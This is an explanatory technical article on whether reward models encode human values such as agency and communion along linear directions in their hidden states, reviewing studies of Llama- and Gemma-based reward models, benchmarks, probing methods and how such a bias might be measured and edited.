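# Locating and editing value directions inside reward models

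## What is a value direction in a reward model?

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, which is higher for responses that people would be more likely to choose. Developers use these numbers to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. A value direction, if such a thing exists, is a direction in the space of the reward model's internal activations along which responses differ in how much they stress some human value, such as freedom or friendship.

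The question matters in practice because reward models differ in the values they reward. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson et al., 2026) found that reward models built from Meta's Llama models tend to score words about individual achievement higher, while those built from Google's Gemma models tend to score words about human connection higher. If such a bias lies along one direction, a developer could in principle find and reduce it. No published study appears to have tried this with those two values inside a reward model. The relevant evidence comes from the scores reward models give to value words, attempts to read values out of ordinary language models, and edits that remove other attributes, such as length or hedging, from reward models.

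### From language model to reward model

Most reward models begin as language models. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a long vector of numbers that holds what the network has computed about the text up to that point. The output layer turns the final hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

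To make a reward model, developers replace that output layer with a reward head, which produces one number. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual recipe: take the final-layer hidden state h at the last real token of the response, and pass it through a linear layer:

r = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of weights with the same length as h, and b is a constant. The last token is the natural choice because in these models each token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole response. Since h is the head's only input, a feature of the response can affect the score only if h reflects it.

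The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected" by a human annotator or an automatic judge. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which gives each item a hidden strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns that fraction into σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The training loss for a pair is then

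−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model gives the chosen response 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, σ(−1) is about 0.27 and the loss is 1.31, so training changes the weights much more. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1, so a reward is meaningful only relative to another reward for the same prompt. The constant b also cancels, so the difference in reward is w·(h_chosen − h_rejected), and a value can change a ranking only through the difference between the two hidden states.

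Small biases in a reward model's scores can considerably affect the language model trained on them. In the idealised version of RLHF that Christian and colleagues describe, the trained model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(β·r), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly it counts. With β at 1, a consistent half-point advantage for "freedom" over "friendship" would multiply the odds of "freedom" against "friendship" by about 1.65.

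Switching to a reward model with different leanings is not always practical. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that RLHF can go significantly worse when the reward model does not share a lineage with the language model being trained. A team training a Gemma model may therefore need a Gemma-based reward model, which is part of the appeal of editing the one it already has. Teams also use reward model scores to filter training data and to pick the best of several answers to a prompt, so a correction inside the reward model would carry over to those uses.

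### Directions and the linear representation hypothesis

A direction is a vector v of length one in the same space as the hidden states. The dot product v·h measures how far a hidden state h lies along v. In a two-dimensional example with v = (0.8, 0.6) and h = (3, 1), v·h = 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. Real hidden states have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many directions.

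The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that such directions correspond to concepts. It grew out of work on word vectors, where the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a simple formal version, in which a hidden state is a sum of vectors, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, one for each concept present. The hidden state of a short English answer praising freedom would then include a vector for English, one for brevity, and one for freedom as a value. Removing that value would mean subtracting its vector. Most editing methods in this field rely on some version of this idea, whether or not their inventors take it literally.

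Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the current popularity of the term "linear representation hypothesis" to Nelson Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They distinguish a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because any feature that fails the test can be excluded from the "some". *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) judges the strong form almost certainly false for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but finds abundant evidence that directions approximate some features well over a useful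 range. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

So no general result settles the question for a value like agency, and researchers have to check. Lee and colleagues argue that the check makes sense only for a stated model, place in the network, feature and set of texts. Their best example is a small network trained on records of Othello games. Linear readouts were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, but accuracy rose to 99% when researchers redefined the feature as "my" discs versus "your" discs, using the same network and games. Values are much harder to define than Othello discs, so a failed search for one may only mean that the researchers described it in the wrong terms.

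Neither the theory of linear structure in language models nor most of the experiments on it automatically applies to reward models. The mathematical results cover a language model's last layer and assume the output step that converts hidden states into word probabilities. Developers remove that step when they build a reward model. The experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, but the reward head reads from the last layer.

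### Three claims that travel together

To say that a reward model "has a value direction" may mean any of these:

1. A simple linear readout can tell from the hidden state how strongly a response expresses the value.
2. The value, as the hidden state encodes it, changes the score.
3. An editor can change the value's part in the score and leave everything else alone.

Showing that a reward model represents something and showing that its score depends on it require separate evidence. A probe is a linear readout fitted to hidden states, and a successful one shows that the hidden states contain the information. In Lee and colleagues' terms, this is evidence that a representation has formed, not that the model uses it. For example, a probe could very likely detect from a reward model's hidden states whether a response is in French, yet the score might not depend on the language. To show use, a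 researcher has to change the hidden state along the direction and check whether the score moves as predicted.

Behavioural tests have the reverse limitation. If a reward model reliably scores "love" above "freedom", some difference between the two words affects the score, but the test cannot show where in the network that difference is represented or whether it is represented along a single direction.

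Clean editing is the most demanding of the three. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define it for language models as adding a vector that changes one concept without changing others. They prove that, under their definitions, the right vector raises the probability of the target concept and leaves unrelated concepts unchanged. Two concepts count as unrelated only if they can vary independently. Language and gender qualify, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination. It is much less obvious that agency can vary independently of, say, confidence of tone or quality of advice.

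A probe can also pick up concepts that are correlated with its target in the dataset. Park and colleagues note that if the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for French could absorb some information about gender. Removing the probe's direction would then remove some of that information too. Similarly, if the responses that stress achievement in a preference dataset are also the more accurate ones, an edit aimed at achievement could also change how the model scores accuracy. Checking that two directions are perpendicular is not enough to show that they represent independent concepts, because training determines a language model's vectors only up to an invertible linear transformation, which can change the angles between them.

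People who edit reward models mostly treat linearity as an assumption to test. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) use it as a first-order approximation and distinguish the biases that a linear edit fixes from those it doesn't.

### Agency and communion

The two values, agency and communion, come from psychology, where they are nicknamed "the Big Two". David Bakan introduced the terms in 1966, using agency for a being's existence as an individual and communion for its part in some larger whole. Andrea Abele and Bogdan Wojciszke later developed much of the modern research on them. *Facets of the Fundamental Content Dimensions* (Abele, Hauke and colleagues, 2016) defines agency as the qualities that help a person reach goals, such as being ambitious or capable, and communion as those that help to form and keep relationships, such as being friendly or fair. The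 usual shorthand is "getting ahead" and "getting along". The same pair also describes what people value, with power, wealth and status on the agentic side and trust and harmony on the communal side. In the same study, both dimensions emerged from the self-descriptions of 1,808 people in six countries, including China, though many of the participants were students.

Agency and communion are separate dimensions rather than opposite ends of one. Abele, Ellemers and colleagues report in *Navigating the Social World* that people across the world tend to see the elderly as warm but incompetent and the rich as competent but cold, while in most societies people see the middle class as both warm and competent. A single "agency–communion axis" running from communion to agency would measure agency minus communion, so a response high in both would score near the middle, as would a response with neither.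 A reward model might encode this contrast, two separate directions, or some less orderly structure.

A neutral balance is also hard to define. Abele (2022) credits Wojciszke with showing that agency is tied more closely to the perspective of the person acting, and communion to that of the observer. If even people weight the two differently depending on their standpoint, "unbiased" has no obvious meaning for a reward model, and an editor has to choose a target.

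Research on reward models has so far used a narrower version of these concepts. Christian and colleagues took words that experts had coded as agentic ("success", "skills", "capability") or communal ("love", "friends", "relationships") and scored them as one-word answers to short questions. They did the same with a dictionary for another psychological scheme, the five moral foundations (authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity).

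### How researchers test reward models

Anyone who edits a reward model needs to know whether it still works. The standard measure is pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response known to be better. Random guessing yields 50%. *RewardBench* (2024) made this the common measure, using chat, reasoning and safety prompts that each have one chosen and one rejected response.

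A model can do well on such pairs for bad reasons, such as favoring longer answers when the better answers happen to be longer. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is designed to detect this. The same language model wrote most of the right and wrong answers, and each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Pairing every right answer with every wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the Normal split, both answers have the same style. In the Easy split, the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in the Hard split, the wrong one does.

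In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" wrongly replaced by "entanglement". A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66. At the time, a leading reward model scored 46.6%, below chance, when style favored the wrong answer. The Hard split is useful for checking edits because removing a preference for length should raise the score, while accidentally damaging the model's ability to judge content should lower it.

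RewardBench 2 lowers the score a model can get by guessing. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so chance is 25%. Malik and colleagues found that models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench. The six domains are factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. The best model in their results, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1, with 98.4 on focus but only 66.3 on precise instruction following. It still led when Fein and colleagues tested it for their 2026 paper. The overall score weights the six domains equally, whatever their size, so one extra error among the 160 instruction-following prompts lowers it by about 0.1 points, while one among the 495 focus prompts lowers it by about 0.03. A drop of a few tenths of a point after an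 edit could therefore come from only a few extra instruction-following errors.

None of the six domains measures whether a reward model scores "freedom" above "love" as an answer to what matters most. Most of them compare right answers with wrong ones, and "freedom" is not a wrong answer to that question. The ties domain comes closest to measuring such a preference. It has 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and keeps the spread among the correct answers smaller than the gap to the incorrect ones. A model that scored "red" far above the other colors would do worse.

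## Do reward models score agency and communion differently?

Reward models score agency and communion differently, at least when the answer is a single word. Llama-based reward models lean moderately towards agency, and Gemma-based ones towards communion. These leanings come from the base models, and ordinary preference training shrinks them but doesn't reliably remove them. Most of the evidence comes from two papers by one group, based mainly at the University of Oxford, and all of it is behavioural.

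### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", supplied each token in the model's vocabulary as the complete answer, and sorted the tokens by score. This exhaustive token search requires scoring about 256,000 answers for a Gemma-based model and 128,000 for one based on Llama 3. Much of the list is junk, because the vocabularies include word fragments, bits of computer code and emoji. But the search is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, which sampling could miss.

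That study included two small reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data. Variants of "love" dominated the top of the Gemma-based model's list, where "wonder" and "hope" also appeared. "Freedom" was first on the Llama-based model's list, with "opportunity" and "discovery" a little further down.

This example needs cautious interpretation. The Llama-based model gave "freedom" 3.36 and "LOVE" 3.25, a difference of 0.11, but gave lowercase "love" 2.28. Capitalizing "love" therefore changed the score about nine times as much as replacing "LOVE" with "freedom". Christian and colleagues (2025) also found that more common words tended to get higher scores. For the "greatest thing" prompt, this held in five of the ten models even after they accounted for how positive each word was. A convincing test of values needs many words, several phrasings and more than two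 models.

The 2025 paper also gave a first hint that the base model matters in general. On its own, whether two reward models shared a base model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how similarly they ranked tokens. The models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard also accounted for most of that quarter, but the best-fitting regression still included the base model.

### Ten reward models and 54 prompts

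In their 2026 study, Christian and colleagues replaced hand-picked examples with dictionaries that psychologists had validated. The agency and communion dictionary, which Agnieszka Pietraszkiewicz and colleagues published in 2019, consists partly of word stems such as "achiev*", where the asterisk stands for any ending. Expanding the stems automatically would have added unrelated words ("win*" also covers "winter" and "wing"), so the researchers wrote out the plausible endings by hand. This gave 963 words, of which 162 were nouns. They report using 263 agency and communion words in their main analysis, but in their appendix they describe the list for that analysis as the 162 nouns. For the five moral foundations they used 2,040 words, all from the "virtue" side of each foundation.

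The 54 prompts are variations on two questions, one asking for the best thing and the other for the worst. Each question has 27 versions, which combine three adjectives ("greatest", "best" and "most good" for the positive question), three endings ("ever", "of all time" and "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word. The prompts therefore test whether the result depends on wording, but not whether it carries over to other subjects, such as career advice or a quarrel between friends.

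All ten reward models were on the RewardBench leaderboard, with four built on Gemma 2 and six on versions of Llama 3. Their raw scores are not comparable. In the 2025 data, the average token scored −30.4 in one Gemma-based model and +16.6 in one Llama-based model. The researchers therefore converted scores to ranks and, for each model and prompt, took the median rank of the agency words and of the communion words.

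On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Christian and colleagues report an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the two families' averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The tendency is real, but the families overlap a lot. With two bell curves that far apart, a random draw from the higher one would be higher than a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time.

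The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. Llama-based models ranked communion words higher as answers to "the worst thing ever" than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked agency words higher. This is the best evidence that the difference is about value. If Gemma-based models gave higher scores to "love" and "friends" because those words were familiar, they would do so for both questions. The reversal also limits how a linear reward head could produce the difference, since its weights are the same for every prompt.

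The results for moral foundations are less convincing. On positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On negative prompts, only the difference for care clearly reversed. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction. Gemma-based models, for example, ranked sanctity words higher than Llama-based models did, both as the best thing in the world and as the worst. That looks more like a general boost for certain words than a difference in what the models score as good. The difference for fairness was not significant on negative prompts.

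The very top of each ranking matters most, since RLHF pushes language models towards it. Looking only at tokens that both vocabularies share, Christian and colleagues counted how many of each model's ten highest-scoring tokens belonged to each category:

| Base model family | Communion tokens in the top ten (average) | Agency tokens in the top ten (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 5 | 0 |
| Llama | 3.67 | 2.33 |

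Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their highest-scoring words. They lean towards agency only in comparison with Gemma-based models, so a developer who removed all trace of agency from a Llama-based reward model would overcorrect. The researchers infer that the difference would carry over to language models trained on these scores, which is plausible, but they did not train any to test this.

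In the ten-model comparison alone, part of the difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based models could come from size or from a developer's habits. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. Two of the large Gemma-based models are also versions of the same product. The controlled training runs and the comparisons of base models make the base model the likely cause.

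### From single words to longer answers

Language models rarely answer in one word, and the score for "freedom" may be a poor guide to the score for three paragraphs of advice that stress independence. The 2025 paper moved towards longer text by using Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an existing algorithm for finding prompts that break a language model's safety training. The algorithm starts with filler text and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. On the small Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring two- and three-token answers it found for the "greatest thing" prompt were "LOVE" and "LIFE" with some formatting marks attached. A longer search without the one-word instruction produced a cheerful, ungrammatical string that included "authentic Love".

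Christian and colleagues cite these searches as preliminary evidence that one-word results extend to longer sequences. But they are weak evidence for the agency and communion difference. The short searches used only a Gemma-based model, so they can't show how a Llama-based one would differ, and no language model would write the longer strings.

*The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared reward scores for Standard American English and African American Vernacular English, both for isolated words and for whole texts. Isolated words found only in the African American Vernacular English texts scored higher than words found only in the standard ones, but full reasoning texts in the dialect received penalties that varied with the task and the reward model. A word-level preference can therefore disappear or reverse in a full response. This may also be true of agency and communion, but no study appears to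 have made the same comparison for them.

### The same difference in the base models

If reward models inherit the difference, the language models they start from should already show it. Christian and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They gave each model the same 54 prompts and, instead of a reward, recorded the log-probability of each agency or communion noun as the next token. Only 82 nouns were single tokens in both vocabularies. On positive prompts, Llama again ranked the agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked the communion nouns higher. The pattern reversed on negative prompts.

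This held for both the instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests, and the versions that were only pretrained. So the difference predates both instruction tuning and the reward model's training. The cause within the pretraining data or procedure is unknown.

The second method turns the difference between two language models into a reward. Solving the idealised RLHF formula, with its factor exp(β·r), for r gives the reward that would have turned one model into the other:

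r(x, y) = (1/β)·log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

Here π₁(y|x) and π₂(y|x) are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to answer y given prompt x. The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The formula can also describe how two models differ when neither was trained from the other, as with Gemma and Llama. If π₁ is Gemma and π₂ is Llama, the implicit reward is high for answers to which Llama gives relatively more probability than Gemma does.

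In practice, the raw log-ratio puts junk at the top. Suppose one model gives a stray symbol a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a million. The log-ratio is then 13.8, though neither model would ever write the symbol. A word that goes from a probability of 0.2 to 0.6, which is a large change in behaviour, gets only 1.1. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities, and call the result the mixture-weighted log-ratio:

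MWLR = ½(p + q)·(log q − log p)

with p for the first model's probability and q for the second's. In the invented example, the word now scores 0.44 and the symbol about 0.000007. Swapping the two models flips the sign of every score and leaves the sizes alone, which is convenient for describing a contrast between two models.

To check that the measure finds real differences in values, the researchers created one by fine-tuning Gemma 2 2B to answer the "best thing" prompts with ten authority words, such as "obedience", "hierarchy" and "duty". They held back nine prompts for testing. When they compared the altered model with the original, using the same chat format as in training, all ten words appeared in the top ten. Across the virtue and vice lists for all five moral foundations, only the authority virtues had a nonzero score. The test was easy because 50 passes over 360 examples had made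 the altered model answer with one of those ten words every time. It shows that the measure can detect a blatant change, but not that it would detect a subtle one.

When the measure was applied to the unmodified models, with Gemma 2 2B as the first and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" ranked first among 85,517 shared tokens, with a score of 0.50. "Love" ranked second to last, at −0.39, above only a Markdown formatting mark. The procedure did not look for agency or communion, so finding them at opposite ends suggests that this is among the larger differences between the two models on this question. The rest of the list is less clear-cut, with "Friend", for example, sixth on the Llama side.

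The researchers then compared every instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, 21 pairs in all. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap mostly grew with model size. For Llama 3.2 3B, it rose from 0.89 against the smallest Gemma model to 1.94 against the largest. This largely resolves the concern about size in the ten-model comparison, because the direction of the difference is the same whichever family has the larger model. The growth with size is harder to interpret because the measure weights each word by its probability, so scores can increase simply because larger models concentrate more probability on a single answer. The 21 comparisons also cover only two words and one prompt.

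All of these measurements come from the output layer that the reward head replaces. The head is not pretrained, so whatever carries the difference into the reward model must lie in the layers below it. This narrows the search but doesn't show whether the difference lies along a single direction. Christian and colleagues say that showing how reward models inherit values will require mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computations. They have released the checkpoints from their training runs, which would allow a direct test.

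### What preference training changes

To isolate the base model's effect, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct, using the same data and settings for both. They used the standard Bradley-Terry loss and made two passes over the data. One set of runs used about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a dataset used to train several leading reward models. Others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps and used it to score the whole vocabulary on the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

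In the Skywork runs, the value gap was widest at the first snapshot and narrowed over the first four. It then stayed about the same from roughly a third of the way through training until the end. The two models moved towards each other but didn't fully close the gap. The Gemma-based one raised agency words such as "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision".

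The gap in these runs is in average ranks across the dictionary, and it doesn't always show in the highest-scoring tokens. At the end of training, the Llama-based model's top five were "groot", "LOVE", ".SUCCESS", "LIFE" and "imagination". The Gemma-based model's were variants of "Wonder" and "sonder" (a recently coined word for realising that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own), plus "Possibility". The Gemma-based model leaned more towards communion by average rank, but anyone who looked only at the top five would have guessed that the Llama-based model did.

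The amount of data mattered more than its source. About 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to overcome the gap between the Llama- and Gemma-based models. That threshold is rough because the researchers fixed the random seeds and report no repeat runs, so chance may account for some of the difference between dataset sizes. They also used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. Full fine-tuning might remove more of the base model's influence with the same data, but they didn't try it.

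Two further comparisons suggest that training on 100,000 preference pairs does not always remove the gap. The first uses the Generalizable Reward Models (GRMs) that Rui Yang and colleagues built on Gemma and Llama in 2024. These were trained on a mixture of about 632,000 preference pairs and then on the Skywork data, yet Christian and colleagues still found a striking gap. Unlike ordinary reward models, GRMs keep the base model's output layer alongside the reward head, and an extra term in the loss preserves the hidden states' ability to generate text. This design is meant to help reward models handle unfamiliar text, but Christian and colleagues suggest that it may also preserve the base model's values, including its biases. They say more targeted experiments are needed to know.

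The second comparison adds Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. A reward model built on it leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. The gap between the Qwen-based and Llama-based models did not narrow during the Skywork run, and may have widened. It was still there with 106,000 pairs of Unified Feedback, the largest amount tested. So the result for Llama and Gemma may partly reflect how far apart those two models were at the start.

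### Why the difference might outlast the data

A similar pattern appears in language models. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) examines how they balance honesty against kindness. In the test, someone has baked a cake, another person privately rates it from one to five stars, and the language model chooses what that person would say from eight options such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The researchers fitted a cognitive science model of polite speech to these choices. It represents the speaker's aims as a weighted sum of three goals: conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing to balance the two well.

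They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two preference datasets and two training methods, eight combinations in all. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The dataset affected how each model's weights changed, but the two base models' profiles did not converge. Qwen kept a higher weight on information, and Llama kept a higher one on how the speaker comes across.

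Half of these runs used reinforcement learning, and all of them took their rewards from the same reward model, ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3. Sharing a reward model made the systems more similar on one measure, the balance between truth and kindness that the speaker wants to project, but did not equalise them on the others. The base model can therefore influence RLHF through both the reward model and the language model being trained.

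The match with agency and communion is only loose. Qwen generally ended up with a lower weight than Llama on making the listener feel good, yet the Qwen-based reward model favoured communion words more than the Llama-based one did. Both results can be true, since the model sizes and tasks differ, but they are a reason not to treat a high score for "friendship" as a sign of kindness in general.

One explanation for the persistence is that preference data contain little information about values. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked language models' expressed values across stages of training and found that preference training on widely used datasets barely changed them. In those datasets, the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. When preference training used synthetic datasets in which the two answers differed sharply in values, it could override what the model had learned earlier.

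The same reasoning fits reward models, although the study did not examine them. If both answers to a question about job offers emphasize ambition equally, training on that pair should barely change how the model scores ambition. A reward model could learn a great deal about accuracy and formatting from a hundred thousand such pairs while keeping most of its inherited leaning.

Balanced data may not be enough either. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B different starting biases by training it on survey answers typical of Democrats or Republicans in varying proportions. They then tried to undo the biases with two kinds of further training. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, brought every version back to neutral when the new data were close to an even mix. Direct preference optimisation, which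 trains a language model on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, left the models near their starting bias when the dataset was balanced. To undo the strongest biases, it needed data with a clear majority of answers from the other side.

Direct preference optimisation is the closer parallel of the two because it learns from the same kind of pairwise comparison as a reward model. If reward models respond to data in the same way, a developer who wants to neutralise a Llama-based one through training would need preference pairs that actively favour communion, and would need to know how strongly the pairs should favour it. But political survey answers are very different from one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, and nobody seems to have tried this on a reward model.

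## Are values readable as linear directions?

All the evidence on agency and communion so far comes from models' outputs (reward scores and word probabilities), but a value direction would have to be in the hidden states. In language models, simple probes can detect human values in hidden states moderately well, and adding a value's direction makes a model express that value more. In reward models, researchers have found directions that track qualities such as humour and verbosity, but no one appears to have published a probe for agency or communion. The case for an agency–communion direction therefore depends on how well the findings about language models apply to reward models.

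### How to estimate a direction

The simplest method is the difference of means. A researcher gathers texts that express a value and texts that don't, runs them through the model, and averages the hidden states of each group at a chosen layer. With μ₊ and μ₋ for the two averages, the direction is

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

A probe takes more work, because the researcher has to search for the vector that best predicts the labels. A logistic probe sets the probability that a text expresses the value at σ(v·h + b) and adjusts v and b until the true labels are as probable as possible. A ridge probe predicts a number, such as a rating from 1 to 6, by minimising the squared error plus a penalty λ‖v‖². Without a penalty, a probe with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples could fit almost any set of labels. When the data have a mean of zero, the ridge solution is

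v = (C + λI)⁻¹c

where C is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, I is the identity matrix, and c is the covariance between the hidden states and the label. If the label has only two values, c points along the difference of means. So a ridge probe starts from the difference of means and bends it away from directions in which the hidden states vary a lot for other reasons. With a very large λ the bending disappears.

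One direction may not hold all the information about a value. In iterative nullspace projection, the researcher fits a probe with unit direction v and removes that direction by replacing each hidden state h with h − (v·h)v. The researcher then fits a new probe to what remains, and repeats the process until a new probe does no better than chance. The number of rounds roughly indicates how many directions carry the information. Fein and colleagues use nullspace projection to edit reward models.

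Unlike these methods, a sparse autoencoder doesn't need labelled examples. Its encoder turns a hidden state into a long list of feature activations, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of one vector per active feature. The researcher then has to work out what each feature stands for. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) ran most of their experiments with autoencoders that had about 131,000 features, of which only ten or so were active at a time.

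### Why the best readout may not be the direction to edit

A vector can read a property very well from a model's hidden states even if the hidden states change along a different direction when the property changes. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains this with brain recordings. Suppose one electrode picks up a signal of interest plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, which gives weights of (1, −1). The second electrode gets as large a weight as the first although it picks up none of the signal, so a surgeon who used the weights to decide where to cut could cut in the wrong place.

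A filter is the vector that extracts the signal, and an activation pattern is the vector that shows how the data change with it. Here the filter is (1, −1) and the pattern is (1, 0).

In the second example, two groups have averages of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so they differ only in the first channel. But the two channels are negatively correlated within each group, so a filter that separates the groups can use the second channel to cancel noise in the first. The best filter is proportional to (1, 2), which gives the uninformative second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the group label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

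This difference matters for editing. Removing the direction (1, 2) from these data leaves 89% of the distance between the group averages, and the best remaining readout still correlates with the label at about 0.79. Removing (1, 0), the difference of means, leaves only the second channel, which contains no information about the group. This is also why nullspace projection with ordinary probes can take many rounds.

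Haufe and colleagues prove that a filter w can be converted into its pattern a:

a = Cov(h)·w / Var(w·h)

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how much a probe's weight vector differs from its pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their probes predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into a run without the reasoning. Across 150 probes, the median cosine similarity between the weight vector and its pattern was 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen, or angles of more than 70 degrees. The pattern and the difference of means were almost the same vector, with a median cosine of 0.99. The weights also depended more on the training examples than the difference of means did. When the researchers refitted each probe on different subsets of questions,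 the least similar pair of weight vectors had a median cosine of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.99 for the difference of means.

The difference of means can still be a poor way to read values. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* points out that it uses only the two group averages, while a logistic probe learns from every example and may separate the groups better. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compares three linear methods for predicting which of two conflicting instructions Llama 3.1 8B will follow. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two outcomes) peaked at 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.92 for logistic regression, and 0.97 for a version of the difference of means that corrects for correlations between dimensions. The difference of means therefore did barely better than a classifier that saw only basic facts about each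 prompt, such as the type of instruction in dispute, which reached 0.80.

A sensible default is to edit along the difference of means, then use a separately fitted probe to check how much of the value is still readable.

### A worked example with agency and communion

A researcher might start with the prompt "I've been offered a better job in another city, but all my friends live here. What should I do?" An agentic answer might recommend the job for the skills and independence it would bring. A communal answer might recommend staying because close friendships are hard to replace. The researcher runs the prompt through the reward model once with each answer and records the final-layer hidden state at the last token, which is the input to the reward head. Both answers should end with the same token, or the comparison will pick up the difference between, say, a full stop and an exclamation mark.

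Subtracting the communal hidden state from the agentic one cancels much of what they share, including most of the information about jobs and cities. Averaging these differences over several hundred prompts then cancels the quirks of individual answers.

Suppose that hidden states had only three dimensions, for agency minus communion, pleasantness and length. Subtracting the communal answer from the agentic one for three prompts might give (2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 1) and (2, 0, −1). Their average is (2, 0, 0), which points only along the value dimension. But if the communal answer were one unit more pleasant in every pair, and the answers matched in length, the average would be (2, −1, 0). That vector is about 27 degrees from the value dimension, and it would make any pleasant answer look less agentic than it is. Removing it from a reward model would also change how the model scores pleasantness.

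This is a realistic worry, since word frequency and length also affect some reward models' scores. The best control is to write the answers so that the agentic one is more pleasant, longer or more plainly worded about half the time. A researcher can also correct for what imbalance remains by fitting

h_agency − h_communion = v + p·(difference in pleasantness) + f·(difference in word frequency) + l·(difference in length) + error

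where v, p, f and l are all vectors. The vector v is then the expected difference between two answers that match on all three controls. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) calls a model of this kind an encoding probe, because it predicts the hidden state from properties of the text instead of the other way round. Its coefficients are patterns, not filters, so they suit editing. But no regression can separate communion from pleasantness if the communal answer is always the more pleasant one.

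The subtraction gives only the contrast between agency and communion. Because these are separate dimensions, the researcher would also need answers that stress both values and answers that stress neither. The researcher could then average all the answers that stress agency, with or without communion, and subtract the average of the rest to get a direction for agency alone. The same method works for communion.

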